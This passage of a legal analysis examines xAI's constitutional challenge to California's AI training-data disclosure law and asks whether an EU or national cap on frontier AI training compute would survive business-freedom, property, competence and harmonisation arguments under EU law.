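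On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had offered generalities about the AI industry without showing what was distinctive about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance must give away anything valuable. The ruling therefore gives little indication of what would happen if a developer proved that a law exposed a real secret.

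The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of the judge's reasoning on compelled speech. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products, and applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. He thought it implausible that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim once the parties had gathered evidence, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. He rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, partly because the statute lists what a summary must contain and xAI itself seemed to have no trouble using the word "dataset".

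xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, California told the appeals court that the law served an important interest in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems. On 18 November, xAI asked the court to reverse Judge Bernal. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November.

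AB 2013 applies to models released since January 2022, although California enacted it in September 2024. Sokhansanj notes that this could help xAI later. Under *Monsanto*, a company's expectations when it created the information matter, and a developer choosing its data in 2023 had no reason to expect that it would have to describe that data. But even if xAI proves a taking, it might not get the permanent injunction it wants. If California's courts would award compensation, money is probably the proper remedy under *Knick*.

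### Whether takings claims will multiply

Musser expects more of these disputes. AI companies depend on trade secrets more than most industries do, because patents don't cover abstract ideas and copyright requires a human author, whereas model weights are produced by a training process. Rivals can also copy much of a model's behaviour by studying its answers, so companies guard any detail that might help them. Legislatures often require disclosure because they can't agree on stricter rules. Musser thinks that most present laws require too little disclosure to threaten a real secret, but that some future ones will require more.

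His argument about disclosure is persuasive, but it is a reason to prefer a cap. He advises legislatures to consider rules with numerical standards, which companies can meet without revealing how they work. A compute threshold is such a standard. A developer may have to report to the department how many operations it plans to use, but it doesn't have to share that number with competitors.

The charter system that would follow the pause is more exposed to a takings claim, since inspectors would see a company's methods and perhaps its weights. Musser suggests that the government could avoid promising secrecy to companies that apply for a licence, so that they could not later claim to have relied on it. He notes that some scholars think this would make companies give up a constitutional right in return for permission to operate. *Horne* gives those scholars some support. The government had compared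 the raisin scheme with the pesticide rules in *Monsanto*, and Chief Justice Roberts replied that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." He meant that selling ordinary food isn't a special benefit for which the government may demand property in exchange. At least in the sponsors' view, frontier models are much closer to dangerous pesticides than to raisins.

Congress would do better to promise confidentiality and keep the promise. The department can inspect a training run without publishing what it learns, and California's SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. If Congress did want to release such information, Musser recommends letting companies claim payment through arbitration, as the pesticide law did. In *Monsanto*, the Court required companies to try arbitration before suing for compensation, but said it was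 too early to decide whether the arbitration scheme itself was constitutional, so Musser slightly overstates the ruling when he says the Court approved the system. A clear route to payment would still make it harder for a developer to persuade a judge to block the law.

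## The freedom to conduct a business under EU law

A developer challenging an EU cap would rely mainly on the freedom to conduct a business, under Article 16 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter recognises that freedom only in accordance with EU and national law, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, usually lets the EU legislature restrict business for a good public reason. Most of the companies that have won were challenging orders or national laws rather than EU legislation.

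### What Article 16 protects

Article 16 covers the freedom to carry on an economic activity, to make contracts and to compete. The Court has also read it to include a company's right to use its own economic, technical and financial resources. A law that stops a developer from using its chips for a large training run restricts that right. The parties would therefore argue about whether the restriction is justified, not about whether the right applies at all, which is the main question in the American speech cases.

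Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any restriction to have a basis in law and to respect the essence of the right, meaning a core that the legislature may not remove for any reason. The restriction must also serve an aim of general interest and be proportionate to it.

The Court explained how lightly it applies this test to business in *Sky Österreich GmbH v Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. An EU directive required Sky to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news programmes, and capped what it could charge them at the extra cost of providing access to the signal, which was zero. The Court upheld the directive. It noted that Article 16 is worded differently from the Charter's other freedoms, and concluded that public authorities may limit business through a "broad range of interventions".

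### The threshold in the AI Act

Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act triggers duties, but the Act sets no upper limit on training compute and developers don't need permission to train. Under the current text of the provision, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Under the part of the preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the developer should tell the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

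Under Commission guidelines described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer can also dispute the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none despite its size. The Act comes closest to a ban where it lets the Commission have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market, but that power applies after the model has been trained and released.

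No court is known to have decided whether the AI Act's threshold complies with the Charter. The nearest ruling concerns another numerical threshold, in the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon challenged these duties in the General Court, which hears such cases before the Court of Justice does. It argued that the legislature should have looked at what each platform does, or at least let a platform rebut the presumption that it is risky. The court answered that judging platforms case by case would have been slower and more expensive. It also held that a company relying on Article 16 must show that the rule is manifestly inappropriate for its aim, not merely that the legislature could have chosen a milder one.

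That reasoning would help the EU defend a compute threshold against the complaint that capability tests are fairer. But Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025). The judgment also concerned duties such as audits and risk assessments, which the General Court noted left Amazon free to run its marketplace, whereas a cap would forbid part of the business itself.

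### How a developer would get to court

Few developers could challenge an EU cap directly, because the regulation would have to concern them individually. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice explained that a law doesn't meet this condition just because someone could list every company it affects. Afton was one of multiple firms that made a fuel additive the EU had restricted. Being one of the few developers able to exceed 10²⁵ operations would not meet the condition either.

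Afton instead went to the English High Court before Britain had passed any law to carry out the directive, and asked it to review the government's intention to apply the restriction. A national court cannot declare EU legislation invalid, so the High Court referred the question of validity to the Court of Justice, which accepted it. A developer could likewise sue over a national authority's plan to enforce the cap, without first starting an illegal training run. If only the Commission enforced the cap, as it does the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the developer might struggle to find a national decision to contest.

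A challenge would be simpler once the pause had ended and an EU body was deciding applications to train. Any refusal would be addressed to the developer, which could challenge it before the General Court and argue that the underlying regulation was invalid. Amazon did this when it challenged the Commission's decision to designate it and, through that decision, the threshold for designation.

Either route is slow, since a reference to the Court of Justice typically takes well over a year. Amazon's attempt to get faster relief is discouraging for developers. In September 2023, the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of advertisements. Six months later, the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious harm, but thought that delaying the law, perhaps for several years, would be worse. A judge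 who believed that large models were dangerous would have a stronger reason to refuse to suspend a cap on training.

### Cases that businesses have won

In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian society that collects music royalties wanted an internet provider to stop its customers from sharing copyrighted songs. The Court of Justice held that a national court could not order the provider to inspect and filter all its customers' traffic indefinitely at its own expense. Such an order would favour copyright holders too heavily over the provider's business, and the filter might block lawful messages and intrude on customers' data.

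A training cap doesn't require anyone to build a monitoring system, but enforcing it might. If the regulation required cloud companies to permanently inspect every customer's computation for signs of a large training run, they could cite *Scarlet Extended* against that requirement. A duty to report customers who rent more than a certain number of chips would be much easier to defend.

*Alemo-Herron* (2013) arose after a London council transferred its leisure services to a private company. The employees' contracts tied their pay to whatever local-government employers and unions agreed from time to time. The company could not take part in those negotiations, and the Court held that agreements reached after the transfer could not bind it. The judgment is unusual because the Court thought that binding the company to them could damage the very essence of its freedom to conduct a business. The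 Court's reasoning depended on the company being unable to bargain over its own contracts, a situation that has little in common with a limit on compute.

*AGET Iraklis* (2016) is the most useful of the three to a developer. A Greek cement company, controlled by the French group Lafarge, wanted to make mass redundancies. Greek law let a minister block them after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy. The Court accepted that a government may review mass redundancies, and held that this power doesn't affect the essence of business freedom so long as dismissals remain possible. But it rejected the national economy criterion as purely economic, and the other two as too vague for an employer to know when the minister would refuse. The right to appeal to a judge didn't solve the problem, because the judge would have had no clearer criteria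 than the minister.

An EU licensing system that let officials refuse a training run whenever they thought it "unsafe" would have the same defect. It would need published conditions as specific as those an American licence would probably require. *AGET Iraklis* concerned a national law, and the Court tends to allow the EU legislature more discretion. Even so, a rule is hard to justify as proportionate if a company cannot predict how it will apply to a decision central to its business.

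The end of the pause has this problem, though the numerical threshold does not. If the pause lasted until officials decided that the new system was ready, a developer would know exactly what was forbidden but not for how long.

### Manganese in petrol

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the limit on the fuel additive MMT in *Afton Chemical*. MMT contains manganese and raises the octane level of petrol. Some studies suggested that it harmed health and damaged engines' pollution controls. In 2009, the EU limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton argued that these limits amounted to a ban and had no scientific basis.

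The evidence was poor. No public body or independent organisation had assessed the health effects of MMT. The car industry's studies found problems, but the producers' did not. The Commission had not proposed a limit, and a committee of the European Parliament had recommended a complete ban without stating its scientific grounds.

The Court upheld the limits under the precautionary principle, which lets a legislature act before anyone has fully demonstrated a risk. The legislature must first identify the possible harm and assess it using the best available data. When the results are inconclusive but real harm remains likely if the risk materialises, it may impose objective, non-discriminatory restrictions. In answer to the complaint about the figures, the Court said that nobody could calculate the exact limit needed to prevent harm from MMT without knowing exactly what that harm might be.

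The EU could defend a limit of 10²⁵ operations in the same way. A developer would say that harmful abilities don't suddenly appear at that number, and the EU would reply that the uncertainty is the reason for having a limit. In *Recital 111* of the AI Act, the legislature already described its figure as an "initial threshold" that should change with the technology.

But the MMT limits had features that the Sanders–Casar pause lacks. They applied while the Commission developed a test for metallic additives, and it had to report by the end of 2012. The limits could then rise or fall depending on the results, and the Court relied on this when it described them as temporary. The economic stakes were also tiny, since less than 0.1 per cent of the fuel sold in the EU contained metallic additives. A cap on frontier training would cost far more, so the EU would need better evidence of danger or a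 shorter restriction.

The precautionary principle also does not allow a legislature to act on a purely hypothetical risk. The EU's lower court said so in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), even as it upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes the risk of cyberattacks involving AI agents more than hypothetical. The risk that a future model will disempower humanity is closer to purely hypothetical. The Court has mostly applied the principle to health, food and the environment, so in justifying a cap the EU would do well to cite the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

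### Snus and bees

The Court has upheld complete bans as well as limits. The EU forbids the sale of snus, a moist tobacco placed under the upper lip, in every member state except Sweden. In *Swedish Match* (2018), the manufacturer argued that newer research had shown snus to be much less harmful than cigarettes, which are legal, and that it helps smokers quit. The Court replied that the effects of snus were still uncertain and that a new product might attract young people who had never used nicotine. It upheld the ban mainly on grounds of proportionality and equal treatment, without relying on Article 16.

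A developer would complain that a cap leaves existing large models in use while forbidding new ones that might be safer. That complaint seems unlikely to succeed on its own after *Swedish Match*, under which the legislature may stop a new product from spreading even if it tolerates an older and possibly worse one.

*Bayer CropScience* (2021) is relevant to companies that already have permission for an activity. In 2013, the Commission severely restricted three pesticides it had previously approved, because new research suggested that they harmed bees. Bayer, which made two of them, challenged the restrictions in the General Court, invoking its rights to property and to conduct a business. It lost there and on appeal. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to wait for scientists to resolve the uncertainty.

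On the day Bayer lost in the General Court in 2018, the chemical company BASF won most of a similar case about another pesticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed what its restrictions would cost or what would happen if it did nothing. EU legislation can be annulled for the same reason. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court annulled part of a reform of cotton subsidies because the Council had left some labour costs out of its calculations. An EU legislature that copied an American bill without studying its effects in Europe would risk annulment too.

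Pesticide law also supports making AI developers prove that a training run is safe. Steptoe's *The Court of Justice of the EU rules that the pre-market approval* describes a ruling that upheld a system in which applicants supply most of the safety evidence. The challengers had argued that the system was not cautious enough.

### Applying the test to an EU cap

A developer would first question the suitability of a cap that covered only training in the EU. The developer could train the same model in Texas and sell it to Europeans over the internet, so the cap would push training abroad without keeping large models out of Europe. The legislature could fix this by also banning the sale in the EU of new models trained above the threshold. That restriction would be broader, but it would serve its purpose better.

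In *Afton Chemical*, the Court repeated the usual rule on necessity, that the legislature must choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures, but it also said that only a manifestly inappropriate measure is unlawful. The General Court relied on the second statement against Amazon. A developer would emphasise the first and could cite the AI Act as a milder measure, because it presumes that a large model is dangerous but lets the company rebut that presumption, whereas a cap would ban the training with no chance of rebuttal.

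The EU would answer that the two rules apply at different times. A company can test a finished model, but the cap applies before the model exists. That answer is reasonable for a new training run, but it doesn't work for the ban on modifying existing models, because anyone can test a model before and after the change. A university that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to study its safeguards would have the strongest case in Europe, and probably in the United States too.

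The last step is to weigh the benefits against the burden. The Court has often said that consumer protection can justify "even substantial negative economic consequences" for some businesses, and preventing a serious attack is at least as important. It would probably also find that a cap respects the essence of Article 16, since developers could still sell existing models and train smaller ones. A cap for a fixed period, with a date for reviewing the evidence, would therefore have a good chance of being upheld. The open-ended pause would be much harder to defend, because the Court could not describe it as temporary, as it did the MMT limits.

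### Property, research and expression

Article 17 of the Charter protects property and requires fair compensation when the state deprives someone of it. Compensation is not normally due when a law only regulates how owners use their property, as a cap would, since a developer would keep its chips and weights. In *Sky Österreich*, the Court said that Article 17 doesn't cover "mere commercial interests or opportunities", and the chance to train a larger model next year is such an opportunity. Sky also lost its property claim because it had signed its contract after the directive came into force. A company that bought chips after the EU adopted a cap would have the same difficulty.

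An order to delete weights would be more serious, but *Booker Aquaculture* (2003) would help the EU defend it. Under an EU directive, fish farms in Scotland had to destroy stocks infected with contagious diseases, and the Court held that the right to property did not entitle them to compensation. As in the American cases, the EU's argument would be weaker if officials ordered a model deleted without evidence that it was dangerous.

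Article 13 provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", which American law never says directly. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court relied on it in ruling against a law that had driven most of the Central European University's teaching from Budapest to Vienna. The law required foreign universities to teach in their home countries as well, and to be backed by an agreement between governments. The Court found that these conditions also violated Article 16. A compute limit doesn't threaten a university's existence, and few universities could afford to exceed it. However, the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, so the EU would have to explain why it left that exemption out of a cap if it did so.

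Freedom of expression, under Article 11, could matter more because it may lead to stricter review. Amazon argued that the Digital Services Act restricted its expression by requiring it to offer product recommendations that don't use a customer's profile. The General Court agreed that ranking products is expression but upheld the duty as a reasonable way to protect consumers. An EU court might also be willing to assume that training involves expression. It would give the legislature considerable discretion to regulate commercial messages, but less to limit political speech. A plain compute threshold should therefore pass, while a ban on politically persuasive models would face much closer review.

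### Whether the EU has the power

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits common rules to improve the internal market. The Court limited that power in *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), when it annulled a directive banning almost all tobacco advertising. A ban on magazine advertisements could remove obstacles to trade, because different national rules might stop a magazine from crossing a border. But a ban on posters, or on advertising printed on café parasols and ashtrays, did nothing to help trade in those objects.

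A ban can still fall within Article 114 if national laws differ, or are likely to, in ways that hinder trade or distort competition. The Court upheld an earlier version of the snus ban in 2004 because member states were adopting different rules. In 2019 it upheld tighter rules on semi-automatic firearms, even though the main purpose of those rules was public safety.

No member state has capped training, so the EU could not point to existing differences between national laws and would have to show that conflicting caps were likely. A regulation that only stopped training would also resemble the ban on ashtrays, because it wouldn't obviously help anyone sell AI across borders. A rule on which models companies may sell throughout the EU would fit Article 114 better, particularly if it guaranteed that models below the threshold could circulate freely. Extending the cap to sales would therefore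 help show both that the cap is suitable and that the EU has the power to adopt it. If Article 114 proved insufficient, the EU could try Article 352, a reserve power, but every government in the Council would have to agree.

The EU also could not copy the bill's penalties. It can require member states to make something a crime, but only through a separate directive, and national courts impose the sentences. The regulation itself could provide for fines. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

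Changing the threshold each year should raise fewer legal problems. EU law lets the legislature give the Commission power to amend the non-essential parts of a law, and the Commission can already amend the AI Act's threshold. The MMT directive allowed officials to reduce the limit to zero if a risk assessment justified it. A developer could argue that the line between lawful and forbidden training is essential, so the legislature should set a range within which the Commission could change the threshold.

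### A cap by one member state

If France alone capped AI training, a company from another member state that wanted to build a training centre near Paris could rely on freedom of establishment, the treaty right to set up a business anywhere in the EU. Under *AGET Iraklis*, the company could invoke that right even against a cap that treated everyone alike, if the cap made setting up in France less attractive. France could justify the cap on grounds of public safety, but not as a way to protect French companies from foreign competition. It would also have to respect the Charter, because a state that relies on an exception to free movement is applying EU law. A French developer whose case had no cross-border element might not be able to use these arguments.

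The AI Act is a more serious obstacle. A member state generally can't add its own restrictions to a subject that EU law has fully harmonised. According to the Act's first recital, member states can't restrict the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. France would answer that a recital isn't binding, and that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and so leaves the regulation of training to member states.

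That argument is only partly convincing when applied to a ban on training alone. Developers must notify the AI Office as soon as they know that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which may be before the run begins, so the Act does address training. A French ban on selling models above the threshold would conflict with the Act much more clearly, because the Act lets companies sell those models once they have met its duties.

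Article 114 lets a state adopt stricter rules after the EU has harmonised a subject, but France could hardly use this exception. The state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to its own territory. The danger from advanced AI is not an environmental or workplace problem, and it is not specific to France. France could also cite national security, which the treaties leave to the member states, but the Court held in *Privacy International* (2020) that a government can't avoid EU law just by citing it.

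A limit on data centres would be legally safer than a cap on training. In 2022, the Netherlands stopped issuing permits for most very large data centres for nine months, citing their use of land and energy. The AI Act is unlikely to displace a rule of that kind, because the rule applies regardless of what the computers do.

Directive 2015/1535 might also require France to notify the Commission of a draft cap and wait at least three months before adopting it. The directive covers national technical rules on products and online services. A ban on selling access to large models would almost certainly be covered. A ban on training might not be, because a developer that trains a model for itself isn't yet providing a service. France would be wise to notify the Commission of either version. In *CIA Security* (1996), a case about Belgian rules for burglar alarms, the Court held that national courts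 may not enforce a technical rule against a company if the state failed to notify the Commission of the rule.
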